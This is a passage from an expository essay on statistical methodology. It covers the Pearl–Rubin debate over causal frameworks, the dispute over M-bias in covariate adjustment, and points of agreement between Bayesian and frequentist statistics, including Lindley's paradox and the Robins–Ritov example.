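The last figure is the sum of 1 for motivation, 3 for the pair of enrolment choices and 15 for the four employment outcomes. Assuming independent errors therefore imposes 104 restrictions beyond simple ignorability, none of which the analyst needs to estimate the average treatment effect.

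Most of the 104 assumptions are cross-world, meaning they link what a person would do in one situation with what would happen to the same person in an incompatible one. For instance, whether someone would enrol if motivated must be independent of whether they would find work if unmotivated. No experiment can test this, because nobody can be motivated and unmotivated at once.

Sometimes the extra assumptions pay for themselves. Suppose the programme works partly through a certificate, M, that employers like, and a researcher wants to know how much it would help without changing who gets a certificate. This is the natural direct effect, the average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0), where M(0) is whether the person would have earned a certificate without the programme. In 2001 Pearl derived a formula for the unfamiliar part:

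E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E(Y | A = 1, M = m) × P(M = m | A = 0).

Suppose that in a randomized trial 70% of participants with a certificate find work, compared with 50% of those without one, and that 20% of the control group earn a certificate elsewhere. The formula gives 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54%. If 45% of the control group find work, the natural direct effect is 54 − 45 = 9 percentage points.

The calculation requires the cross-world assumption that M(0) is independent of Y(1, m). This follows from independent errors but not from a causal graph or a SWIG. In 1992, Robins and Sander Greenland concluded that even an experiment could not identify such effects. Pearl at first thought they had missed the solution because they hadn't written the problem as an equation. He later understood that Robins did not consider the necessary assumptions scientifically meaningful. Pearl argues that people make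 such assumptions all the time, and calls them "the engine by which we conduct our lives". In his example, anyone who says that Chinese bean prices have nothing to do with tomorrow's traffic in Los Angeles is also making a claim about prices that will never occur.

The translation didn't settle the disagreement between Robins and Pearl, but it showed that they accept the same derivation and disagree about a premise. Pearl's example shows that cross-world assumptions can be very plausible. But the beans and traffic in his example have no connection at all, whereas the people who would earn a certificate unaided may well be the ones who would do best on the programme.

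The translation also showed a limit of do-notation. A government that is thinking of closing a voluntary programme needs to know how much it helps the people who enrol, a quantity called the effect of treatment on the treated:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1].

In the job-training example, 80% of participants are motivated, so the average effect on participants is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 points, not 15. Do-notation can't express this effect because nobody enrols under do(A = 0), and the notation can't pick out the people who would have enrolled by choice. A SWIG can pick them out because it has separate nodes for A and Y(a). A full structural causal model can too, and Pearl himself warns that do-notation is less powerful than the equations behind it.

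Wang and colleagues use a SWIG to correct a claim in Pearl's book *Causality*. Pearl had discussed a graph with two treatments, A and B, and another variable, Z. He claimed that the graph does not imply that Y(a, b) is independent of B among people with the same Z and with A = a. Wang and colleagues split both treatment nodes and read from the resulting SWIG that Y(a, b) is independent of B(a), given Z(a) and A = a. Among people with A = a, consistency makes B(a) equal to B and Z(a) equal to Z, so the graph does imply that Y(a, b) is independent of B given Z and A = a.

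### Causes that nobody can manipulate

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland summed up a common view among Rubin's followers as "no causation without manipulation". On this view, race and gender have no causal effects in the ordinary sense, because no experimenter could assign them. Even obesity is doubtful as a cause, since diet, exercise and surgery might change a person's weight equally but affect the heart differently.

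Pearl calls this a hang-up left over from experiments. In *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (2020), he writes that the founders of econometrics would not have hesitated over the equation

damage = f(earthquake intensity, other factors),

while Rubin's followers would spend weeks debating whether earthquakes have "treatment assignments". He argues elsewhere that the effect of an unmanipulable variable can help researchers to work out the effects of manipulable ones, and that they can test claims about it indirectly.

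Weinberger points out that both frameworks are compatible with either answer, since a user of potential outcomes could define them for gender and a user of graphs could refuse to intervene on it. That seems right, and Ibeling and Icard also find the restriction important for method but inessential to the theory. The practical danger is that two analysts may use the same symbols for different interventions.

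De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, gives an example about hiring. T is 1 for men and 0 for women, X is work experience, Y is the employer's rating, and

X = αT + U_X, Y = X + βT + U_Y.

U_X is the applicant's merit. A positive α means that men get more experience than women of equal merit, and β is the employer's bias in favour of men. If α = 2 and β = 1, an analyst who applies do(T = 1) and do(T = 0) to these equations finds that gender changes the rating by α + β = 3. A second analyst with the same data posits potential outcomes, assumes ignorability given experience, compares men and women with equal experience and gets β = 1.

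De Lara explains that 3 is the total effect of gender and 1 is the direct effect, with experience held fixed. This difference doesn't refute the equivalence of the frameworks, because the analysts made different assumptions. If Y(t) means the rating after do(T = t), ignorability is false here because, among applicants with equal experience, the men have less merit. But many textbooks and surveys use the two notations interchangeably, and De Lara warns that a reader who does so with variables like gender can answer the wrong question.

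### Which language helps applied researchers

Pearl (2020), in *What Statisticians Want to Know about Causal Inference*, distinguishes logical equivalence from "modeling equivalence". Polar and Cartesian coordinates describe the same straight lines, but nobody would use polar coordinates to calculate the area of a triangle. Pearl thinks judging whether ignorability holds is "beyond anyone's capacity", while most scientists can judge whether one variable influences another.

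The economist Guido Imbens, who has written a textbook with Rubin, argues in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) that economists seldom need the help graphs offer. He recommends Pearl's books and grants that graphs illustrate assumptions well and simplify problems with many variables, but he says economists mostly use a few well-understood designs with few variables. They do need assumptions such as monotonicity, which are easy to express with potential outcomes, and guidance on estimation, which Rubin and his co-authors provided from the start. Imbens also complains that books on graphs rely on "toy" models. Economists quickly adopted methods from other fields that came with realistic examples, and without such examples graphs can look like "a set of solutions in search of problems".

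Pearl replied point by point. On monotonicity, he wrote out the condition in both frameworks,

Y_x(u) ≥ Y_x′(u) whenever x > x′,

and the two lines were identical, because his framework includes potential outcomes. He denied that economists' standard designs avoid the need for graphs, since most of them hold only after adjustment for other variables, and graphs show which adjustments are safe. He admitted "much truth" in the complaint about examples but blamed economists, whom he accused of warning their colleagues off graphs for decades. He compared their research to a Phoenician fleet exploring the Atlantic in leaky boats with no compass, and called on Imbens, then editor of *Econometrica*, to commission a survey of graphical methods.

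Imbens and Pearl are both right about monotonicity, because they mean different things by Pearl's approach. Pearl includes his equations, which can express monotonicity. Imbens means the graphs, where an ordinary arrow shows only that one variable may affect another, not whether the effect is positive or negative. The argument about usefulness is harder to judge. Imbens points to economics, which did well with few graphs, and Pearl to epidemiology, where he says they became "a second language". Neither example shows which approach leads to fewer mistakes, since the two fields also differ in their data, their questions and what their teachers knew.

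The tone of the dispute was still sharp in 2022, when the journal *Observational Studies* published interviews with Pearl, Rubin, Robins and the economist James Heckman under the title "Rebels with a Cause". Pearl said potential outcomes had survived because researchers resisted a new language and were loyal to "tightly guarded communities". He criticized Heckman for insisting on "home grown" alternatives to existing tools, and in a later introduction he wrote that he disagreed fundamentally with the other three.

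Since then, researchers have moved closer together, at least in print. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe potential outcomes, structural equations and graphs as three closely related languages that are now "broadly taught". Imbens is one of the six authors, and Pearl is among those thanked for comments. Citing Pearl, they state that structural models and potential outcomes are formally equivalent "under some common assumptions". They also mention recent proposals to mark monotonicity on a graph with a plus sign, which would address one of Imbens's complaints.

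Preferences still differ by field. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes potential outcomes as widely adopted in econometrics and in the social and biomedical sciences. Imbens found graphs most popular in computer science, with a following in parts of epidemiology and the social sciences. Both descriptions are experts' impressions rather than counts. Theorists now tend to choose a framework by purpose. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) uses structural models because graphs and equations make the assumptions easier to understand. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), researchers in practice use potential outcomes to study whether a treatment works in general, such as whether training helps people find work, and seldom to study whether it got a particular person her job.

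Wang and colleagues recommend using both languages in one study. The researcher states the question in potential outcomes, sets out her beliefs about the world in a graph or equations, translates them into conditions such as ignorability, and then derives and estimates the answer. Pearl had suggested much the same division in 2020, with graphs for what researchers know and potential outcomes for what they want to know. Translating between the frameworks has not always produced agreement about what to do with data, as in the quarrel over M-bias.

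## A practical disagreement despite equivalence: which covariates to adjust for

Observational studies do not assign treatment at random, but Rubin (2008) argued that researchers should design them to resemble randomized experiments as closely as possible, without looking at the outcomes. His main tool was the propensity score, the probability that a person with given covariates receives the treatment. The researcher compares people who have similar scores but received different treatments.

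*Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) explains how this led to a rule about covariates. A lottery balances all covariates on average, so Rubin and his collaborator Paul Rosenbaum advised researchers to adjust for everything they had measured before treatment. Rosenbaum saw "little or no reason" to leave such a variable out. In a 2008 letter to *Statistics in Medicine*, the epidemiologist Ian Shrier asked whether following this advice could make an estimate worse.

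### How adjustment can create bias

Rubin had worked on the US tobacco litigation, and the first covariate in his table was seat-belt use. Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, used it to illustrate Shrier's problem. Seat belts cause neither smoking nor lung disease. But suppose that people's attitude to social norms (U) affects whether they wear a seat belt and whether they smoke, while their attitude to health and safety (W) affects whether they wear a seat belt and whether they get lung disease:

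smoking ← U → seat-belt use ← W → lung disease.

Epidemiologists call this an M-structure because the arrows form a letter M when U and W are drawn at the top. Seat-belt use is a collider, a variable where two arrows on a path meet. If U and W are independent, the path creates no association between smoking and lung disease, and a plain comparison of smokers with non-smokers is unbiased.

Adjusting for the collider creates an association between its otherwise independent causes. Pearl's simplest illustration is a bell that rings if at least one of two fair coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but when the bell rings, a tail on one guarantees a head on the other. Similarly, people who wear a seat belt despite caring little about norms probably care about their health. Among seat-belt wearers, smokers would therefore tend to be unusually health-conscious, and smoking would look safer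 than it is.

A linear example shows the size of the error. Let every variable have mean 0 and variance 1, let M be the collider, and suppose the treatment T has no effect on the outcome Y:

M = bU + cW + noise,

T = aU + noise,

Y = dW + noise.

T and Y are uncorrelated, so a regression of Y on T alone gives the right answer, 0. If the researcher adds M to the regression, the coefficient of T becomes

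[Corr(T, Y) − Corr(T, M) × Corr(M, Y)] / [1 − Corr(T, M)²] = −abcd / [1 − (ab)²].

If a, b, c and d are all 0.5, both correlations with M are 0.25 and the estimate is −0.0625/0.9375, or about −0.067. The treatment appears to lower the outcome by 0.067 standard deviations for each standard deviation of treatment. If all four are 0.7, the estimate is about −0.32, but coefficients that large are extreme, since U and W then account for 98% of the variation in M. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the error, because it isn't due to chance.

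### The letters in *Statistics in Medicine*

According to *Propensity scores and M‐structures* (Sjölander, 2009), Rubin's first reply to Shrier clarified how propensity scores work but did not discuss whether propensity score methods induce bias in an M-structure. The journal then published letters from Shrier, Pearl and Sjölander, a Swedish biostatistician. Sjölander answered that they "do indeed induce a bias". Pearl (2009), in *Remarks on the method of propensity score*, agreed, explaining that balancing the measured covariates can unbalance the hidden ones, a problem that had been "dormant in the crude estimate".

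The analogy with experiments fails here. In an experiment, no arrow runs from U to the treatment, so adjusting for M can't link the treatment to the outcome.

In a second reply, as Pearl quotes it, Rubin dismissed the three letters as "based on an unprincipled and confused theoretical perspective". Rubin called it "nonscientific ad hockery" to leave out an observed covariate, and said it would be silly not to adjust for gender. Pearl answered that gender can't be a collider in most studies, because no other variable in them causes it. Rubin also argued that Bayesian principles require conditioning on everything observed. Pearl held that prior knowledge includes knowing which adjustments do harm, and that researchers already refuse to adjust for variables on the path from treatment to outcome.

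Rubin argued that, in practice, M-bias hardly ever occurs. He compared it to "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its point". Pearl replied that the bias appears whatever the strengths of the four arrows. He conceded that an exact M-structure may be rare, but thought that partial ones were common. Any covariate associated with both treatment and outcome that causes neither may reflect several hidden factors, some affecting the treatment and others the outcome.

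The problem can be described in Rubin's framework: ignorability holds for the population as a whole but fails among people with the same value of M. According to Ding and colleagues, Sander Greenland and Robins had published an example of this as early as 1986. Pearl blamed the opaque notation of potential outcomes for so many users overlooking the problem. That is plausible, though Rubin's students also had his explicit advice to adjust for everything, which would have misled them in any notation.

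### The exchange on Gelman's blog

In July 2009 Pearl sent his article to Andrew Gelman, a former student of Rubin, and asked for a discussion. In *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*, Gelman admitted that ideas such as the collider of an M-structure "remain completely opaque to me". He guessed that Pearl had in mind errors that happen to cancel, so that fixing one makes the total error worse. He accepted that this could happen but was wary of making it a principle, and preferred to control for every pre-treatment variable he could. He also wrote that "nothing is zero, everything matters to some extent", and doubted that any two variables in social science are ever exactly independent.

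Pearl objected that people were treating a contradiction as a difference in taste. One side told researchers they had no reason to avoid an adjustment that the other side said might be harmful, and they could not both be right. The statistician Larry Wasserman agreed with him in the comments, calling it "a math question with a math answer". Another commenter, Joseph Delaney, who had used causal graphs in his own papers, accepted the mathematics but said it was unclear how often M-bias actually occurs. Pearl and Wasserman were right that the bias exists, but their argument didn't establish how often it occurs.

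A few days later Gelman (2009), in *Rubinism*, cleared up part of the confusion by distinguishing conditioning on a variable in a Bayesian model from adding it to a regression as a predictor. A Bayesian can safely use data on seat belts if the model treats seat-belt use as an effect of two hidden attitudes. But the model then has to contain the same causal knowledge that Pearl wanted researchers to put in a graph, and Pearl replied that he had been arguing this all along.

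Pearl drafted a settlement and published it as *Resolution is Fast Approaching* (Pearl 2009). It said that users of propensity scores should exclude variables that increase bias, and that how to spot them was "a matter of taste". It left the status of M-bias in Bayesian analysis "still in the open". Gelman had described the two of them as "close to agreement", but he had explicitly accepted only that Rubin would keep instruments and intermediate outcomes out of the propensity score, and Shrier had asked about neither. An instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment, as the lottery for training places did.

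Gelman also considered a contest in which statisticians would analyse the same observational data and compare their answers with those from a randomized experiment. He predicted in *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference* that the contest would not be conclusive, because different people do well with different methods and much depends on the details.

### How large the bias is likely to be

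Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, took up a question like Delaney's. They point out that M-bias is roughly a product of four correlations, so it shrinks quickly as the correlations get weaker. It is −0.008 when all four are 0.3 and −0.0016 when all four are 0.2.

They then relaxed the M-structure. If U and W have a correlation of ρ, the estimate without adjustment has a bias of adρ, and adjusting for M changes the bias to

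[adρ(1 − b² − c² − bcρ) − abcd] / [1 − (ab + acρ)²].

M may also affect the treatment and the outcome itself, which makes it a confounder as well as a collider. Ding and Miratrix call the result butterfly bias, after the shape of the graph. With a, b, c and d at 0.5, their formulas give:

| Situation | Bias without adjustment | Bias with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact M-structure | 0 | −0.067 |
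| U and W correlated at 0.2 | 0.050 | −0.044 |
| U and W correlated at −0.2 | −0.050 | −0.094 |
| M also affects T and Y, with coefficients of 0.2 | 0.140 | −0.078 |

A modest positive correlation between the hidden causes is enough to make adjustment slightly better, and a modest confounding effect makes it much better. Ding and Miratrix think such correlation and confounding are normal. In the seat-belt example, income and family background probably shape both attitudes, and people's attitude to health presumably affects whether they smoke. They raised similar doubts about three other examples in the literature. In one, about antidepressants and lung cancer, heart disease is the collider, depression leads to antidepressant use and smoking causes cancer. The example requires depression and smoking to be independent, but depression very likely affects whether people smoke. They concluded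 that in linear systems, except in extreme cases, adjusting for all pre-treatment covariates is "a reasonable choice".

Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted their analysis but not their conclusion. They had concentrated on cases in which the product bcρ is positive, so that the two sources of bias partly cancel. If it is negative they reinforce each other, as in the third row of the table, and Pearl saw no reason why nature should prefer positive correlations. He also argued that the two biases are comparable in size. By his formula, the bias that adjustment creates in an exact M-structure is 20–30% of the bias it is meant to remove if the relevant correlations are between 0.2 and 0.3, and 69–92% if they are between 0.6 and 0.7. (The percentages he printed are higher, up to 137%, but they don't follow from the formula.)

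Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl’s Comment*, objected that Pearl was comparing adjustment in a world where U and W are independent with no adjustment in a world where they are correlated. They agreed that correlations in nature are no more likely to be positive than negative, but one negative correlation is not enough to make bcρ negative. For example, people who respect norms would have to be more health-conscious than average, while one of those two attitudes made them less likely to wear a seat belt. Ding and Miratrix had found no such case in the literature. They still thought adjustment "more likely to help than hurt", but agreed that researchers should check for exceptions where they can.

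Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, tried millions of combinations of positive and negative coefficients and counted how often adjustment changed the bias by at least 0.05:

| Model | Adjustment better | Little difference | Adjustment worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and W correlated | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| M also a confounder | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Both | 50% | 41% | 9% |

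These results support Pearl if M is only a collider, and Ding and Miratrix if it may also be a confounder. When adjustment increased bias in the model with both features, the increase was severe, averaging 2.42. But the percentages come from a grid that counts far-fetched combinations as heavily as realistic ones, so they don't estimate how often adjustment would harm a real study.

By this point nobody in the exchange disputed that M-bias exists or how to calculate it in a linear model. A single counterexample was enough to resolve that part of the dispute. The best default for a researcher who doesn't know the graph depends on how often hidden causes are correlated, in which direction and how strongly, which can't be determined by a theorem. Thoemmes accepts that adjusting for everything usually reduces bias, but sees no point in taking even a small risk that researchers could avoid by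 thinking about the causes. He and his colleagues once spent hours drawing a graph for a study of chronic pain and depression, but still adjusted for all the pre-treatment covariates.

### Current advice

Instruments turned out to be another exception to the rule of adjusting for everything. Suppose that, in a linear model, a hidden confounder affects both treatment and outcome with coefficients of 0.5, and an instrument affects the treatment with a coefficient of 0.5. The bias is 0.25 without adjustment and 0.25/(1 − 0.25), or 0.33, after adjusting for the instrument. Adjustment removes harmless variation in the treatment, so the hidden confounder accounts for a larger share of what remains. Ding and colleagues proved that adjusting for an instrument also increases bias in a wide class of non-linear models, though not in all. Peng Ding, the paper's first author, was one of the two who had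 defended adjusting for everything in 2015.

In 2011, VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser proposed adjusting for every covariate that causes the treatment, the outcome or both, a rule that avoids M-bias without requiring a full graph. The rule excludes seat belts, but it would include an instrument and could exclude a useful proxy for hidden causes that are correlated.

In *Collider stratification bias II*, Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) tell epidemiologists that the size of collider bias matters more in practice than whether the causal structure that produces it is present. They report that M-bias is typically below 5% but can reach 10–25% if the variables interact or are very common, and recommend calculating an upper limit for it. In *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, Bulbulia (2024) teaches researchers to use causal graphs to work out whether their data can identify an effect, and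 warns that the graphs are easy to misuse.

Collider bias is a routine concern in research papers from 2025 and 2026, and some researchers simulate it for their own study instead of relying on a general rule. *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox* (2025) examined whether it could explain a puzzling association between body weight and prostate cancer, and found that the bias was generally under 4%, even when the hidden cause had extremely strong effects. *Associations of genetically predicted interleukin-6 and tumor necrosis factor signaling pathways* (2026), a study of deaths from colorectal cancer, simulated data in which one of its proteins had no effect. Collider bias moved the average hazard ratio, which compares death rates, from 1 to about 1.02. Both studies concern colliders created by selecting patients, not M-structures, but the same kind of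 simulation works for either.

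## Shared practice without agreed foundations: Bayesians and frequentists

Bayesians and frequentists still disagree about whether a hypothesis can have a probability, but many of them now use the same methods. The argument over M-bias was closer to the reverse, since both sides accepted the mathematics but gave researchers different advice. Two theorems explain part of the agreement on methods between Bayesians and frequentists, and better computing probably explains more of it.

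### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, judged a method by its risk, which is its average loss over repeated samples, calculated separately for each possible value of the unknown quantity θ. One method dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one value of θ. A method is admissible if no other method dominates it. These are frequentist ideas because they don't require a prior.

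Suppose a scientist takes one measurement x of θ, with normally distributed error of variance 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate.

| Estimate | Risk |
|---|---|
| x | 1 |
| 1.1x | 1.21 + 0.01θ² |
| 0.9x | 0.81 + 0.01θ² |

The second estimate is inadmissible because the first always has a lower risk. The estimate 0.9x has a lower risk than x if θ is between about −4.4 and 4.4 and a higher risk otherwise, so neither dominates the other. A Bayesian whose prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 9 would also report 0.9x, because the posterior mean is x × 9/(9 + 1).

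A Bayes rule is a method that minimises the average risk under some prior. If θ has finitely many possible values and losses are finite, every admissible method is a Bayes rule. Conversely, every Bayes rule whose prior gives each value positive probability is admissible, because a method that dominated it would have a lower average risk under that prior.

A plot shows why the first half is true when θ has two possible values. Each method is a point whose coordinates are its risks under those two values. Choosing at random between two methods gives the points on the line between them, so together the methods fill a region without dents. An admissible method lies on the lower-left edge, where some straight line touches the region. The slope of that line gives the prior under which the method is best.

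When θ can take infinitely many values, the result holds only under strong conditions. Wald required the range of θ to be closed and bounded, and losses and risks to vary continuously. The measurement example violates the first condition, and there x is admissible but is only a limit of Bayes rules, not a Bayes rule itself. A prior variance of K gives the estimate x × K/(K + 1), which approaches x as K grows. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, list conditions under which every admissible method is at least a limit of Bayes rules. However, some limits of Bayes rules are inadmissible. Charles Stein showed that this is true of the ordinary sample means when a researcher estimates three or more normal means together.

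The statistician George Barnard thought Wald's theorem showed that even people who don't believe in priors should behave as if they did. Few frequentists were persuaded. According to *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis* (Bayarri and Berger, 2004), even those who care about optimal methods tend to see the theorem as a convenient coincidence that helps them rule out bad ones. In *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, Ritov (2025) accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports using a prior to represent one's beliefs. That seems right, because the theorem guarantees only that some prior matches each admissible method, and it may be a prior that nobody holds.

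### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

A frequentist's 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A Bayesian's 95% credible interval contains the true value with probability 95%, given the prior and the data. Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the two kinds of interval agree in large samples.

In the earlier example, seven of ten patients slept better on a drug. The table compares three intervals for θ, the chance that a patient sleeps better on the drug. The flat prior gives every value of θ equal weight, and the sceptical prior is equivalent to adding nine earlier successes and nine earlier failures to the data.

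| Data | Frequentist, large-sample formula | Bayesian, flat prior | Bayesian, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.72 |

In large samples the posterior is approximately normal, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate (here the observed proportion p), with variance p(1 − p)/n, the same as in the frequentist formula. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate because its weight stays fixed.

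The theorem requires a correct, smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, and data that can distinguish the true parameter value from distant ones. The prior must also have a continuous, positive density around the true value. For example, if the true value of θ is 0.7, someone whose prior gives no probability to values above 0.6 will never reach it, however much data they collect.

Bayarri and Berger give an example in which the number of parameters grows with the data. A researcher measures each of n people twice. Each person has their own true value, and all the measurements have the same error variance, σ². With a prior that Bayesians commonly used until fairly recently, the estimate of σ² approaches σ²/2 as n grows. A frequentist calculation reveals the mistake, and a better prior corrects it. Maximum likelihood, a standard frequentist method, gives essentially the same wrong answer.

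### Lindley's paradox

Bayesians and frequentists agree about intervals but not about tests of an exact value. Suppose a researcher takes 10,000 measurements, each with variance 1, to test whether their true mean is zero. The sample mean is 0.0196, which is 1.96 standard errors from zero and gives a p-value of 0.05. A frequentist who uses the customary cutoff rejects the null hypothesis.

A Bayesian also has to describe the alternative. Suppose that, if θ isn't zero, its prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under the two hypotheses, is then

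B = √(1 + n) × exp(−nt² / [2(1 + n)]),

where n is the number of measurements and t is the distance from zero in standard errors. Here B is 14.7, so the data favour the null by about 15 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the null now has a probability of 94%.

The null predicts sample means within about 0.02 of zero. The alternative spreads its probability over values from roughly −2 to 2, so it assigns very little to results near 0.0196. At 0.0196, the probability density is about 5.8 under the null and 0.4 under the alternative. With t fixed at 1.96, B rises from 0.6 for 10 measurements to 1.5 for 100 and 147 for a million. At 16,818 measurements, one can be 95% confident that θ is not zero and also believe with 95% probability that it is zero. Dennis Lindley described the paradox in these terms in 1957.

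Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, argues that there is no contradiction, because the p-value and the Bayes factor measure different things. He also objects to holding t fixed as the sample grows. If θ were 0.0196, a million measurements would put the sample mean about 19.6 standard errors from zero, and both methods would reject the null. If θ were zero, a frequentist who kept the 0.05 cutoff would still reject the null 5% of the time, however large the sample. Robert notes that the frequentist theory of Neyman and Egon Pearson itself suggests a stricter cutoff in larger samples.

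That reduces the conflict, but the Bayesian answer still depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, the same 10,000 measurements favour the null by 147 to 1. If it is 0.02, they favour the alternative by about 2 to 1, and no normal prior centred on zero raises that ratio much further. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) stresses milder cases like this, where both methods point away from the null but the p-value can seem to overstate the evidence against it.

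The conflict comes from giving the exact value zero its own share of the prior probability. Without that share, the same data give a probability of about 2.5% that θ is below zero, which equals the one-sided p-value. Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, showed that the two kinds of evidence can be reconciled in one-sided tests. Someone who thinks, like Gelman, that hardly any effect is exactly zero therefore has little reason to worry about the paradox, but a physicist whose theory predicts exactly zero has more. According to *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020), the mathematics is clear but its meaning is still in dispute. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) attempts another solution.

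### The Robins–Ritov example

In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov described a problem in which a large sample doesn't help a Bayesian who ignores how the data were collected. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012) presents it as a sampling problem, but it applies equally to a randomized trial.

Suppose a computer assigns each patient to a drug with a known probability π(X), where X is the patient's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, so practically no two patients match. The researcher wants to know what share of all patients would recover on the drug. Let β(X) be the unknown chance of recovery for a patient with answers X. A patient who takes the drug and recovers contributes

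P(X) × π(X) × β(X)

to the likelihood. Since π(X) is a known number, it multiplies the likelihood by the same amount whatever β is. It therefore cancels when the researcher compares one possible β with another, just as the 220 and the 55 did in the coin example. By the likelihood principle, the assignment probabilities are irrelevant.

Now suppose half of 1,000 patients have π = 0.9 and β = 0.8, and the other half have π = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The true average is 50%. The drug goes to 450 patients from the first half, of whom 360 recover, and to 50 from the second, of whom 10 recover. A Bayesian whose prior treats all sets of answers alike would see 370 recoveries among 500 patients and expect about 74% of the others to recover too. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a frequentist method, divides each recovery by the patient's probability of getting the drug:

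(360/0.9 + 10/0.1) / 1,000 = 50%.

It is unbiased whatever β is. Robins and Ritov proved that a method that doesn't use π can't be uniformly consistent, meaning that no sample size guarantees a small error for every possible β and π. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), this rules out maximum likelihood, and also Bayesian methods with independent priors for β and π.

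One Bayesian reply is to replace the independent priors with a prior that lets recovery depend on π. The Bayesian would then estimate 80% for one half and 20% for the other, and average them correctly. Bayarri and Berger list Rubin among those who argued that Bayesians sometimes need to take sampling probabilities into account to avoid constructing an impossibly detailed prior. Ritov answers that priors linking recovery to π are built to reproduce the frequentist result and don't represent anyone's beliefs. A statistician might even need different priors to answer different questions about the same data. Ritov's objection is weaker if doctors chose the probabilities according to how ill each patient was, since anyone would then expect π and β to be related.

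Another reply is that a Bayesian doesn't need a guarantee for every possible β, only good results on average over the values the prior makes plausible. Ritov grants that a Bayesian method is consistent under its own prior whenever a consistent method exists, but thinks this is worth little with thousands of parameters. A statistician who considers the parameters similar and unrelated might give them independent priors. Those priors imply near-certainty that the first half of the parameters has almost the same average as the second half, which the statistician probably never meant to assert.

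The proof relies on an artificial worst case. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) explains that the proof uses a new, more finely divided β for each sample size, so it doesn't show that a typical Bayesian analysis goes badly wrong. But in a randomized trial the researcher knows π, and using it has little downside.

### How practice changed

Before about 1990, Bayesians could handle mainly simple models. With 50 unknown quantities, a calculation that tried ten values of each would have to cover 10⁵⁰ combinations. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid this by drawing samples from the posterior. In Gibbs sampling, the best-known version, the computer starts with a guess for every unknown, then replaces each guess in turn with a random draw from that unknown's distribution given the data and the current values of the others. After many rounds,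 the values behave like draws from the posterior, so the middle 95% of the draws for any unknown form a 95% credible interval.

This made it practical to fit hierarchical models, which treat the unknown quantities as draws from a common distribution. Suppose four hospitals' results are measured with errors of variance 1, and their true results vary around zero with variance τ². The maximum-likelihood estimate of τ² is the average of the four squared measurements minus 1, or zero if that is negative. Even if τ² is really 1, the estimate is zero about 26% of the time, and an analyst who took it literally would treat the hospitals as identical. A Bayesian analysis allows for a range of values of τ².

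By 2004, according to Bayarri and Berger, it was relatively standard to fit such models with Bayesian methods, "not necessarily because of their intrinsic virtues" but because the computation was easier. Irizarry (2014) reports in *I declare the Bayesian vs. Frequentist debate over for data scientists* that thousands of biologists look for active genes with a mixed Bayesian and frequentist method, which uses data on all genes to improve the standard error for each one and then puts the result into an ordinary t-test. Both sources are practitioners' accounts rather than counts of published analyses, but they suggest that people adopted Bayesian tools without first changing their philosophy.

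Bayesians in turn adopted frequentist checks. Bayarri and Berger think everyone should accept that a method's reported accuracy must match its actual accuracy over a series of real problems. If a Bayesian's 90% intervals contained the truth only 70% of the time, something would be seriously wrong. *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism* also considers how often stated confidence proves correct across different experiments.

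Checks of long-run error rates sometimes favour the Bayesian method. One simulation used three samples of 20 people to estimate the chance that a patient with a positive test has a disease. A 95% interval should miss the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. The Bayesian interval missed it 2.8% of the time on one side and 2.4% on the other, while a standard frequentist interval missed it 0.04% and 4.4% of the time. In another example, one group's average was more than six standard deviations from the average of the others, but a popular Bayesian check of whether the groups fitted a common normal distribution gave a p-value of 0.41, which did not indicate a problem. A check with better frequentist properties gave 0.01.

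### Conclusions from the same data

Direct comparisons suggest that the two approaches usually favor the same hypothesis but often differ about the strength of the evidence. In a 2011 comparison of 855 t-tests from psychology, cited in Borsboom's *In defense of frequentism*, Wetzels and colleagues found that p-values and Bayes factors almost always agreed about which hypothesis the data supported. But for 70% of the results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, the Bayes factor was below 3 to 1, which Bayesians conventionally regard as weak evidence. In the calculation for Lindley's paradox, a p-value of 0.05 also corresponded to weak evidence, at most about 2 to 1 against the null.

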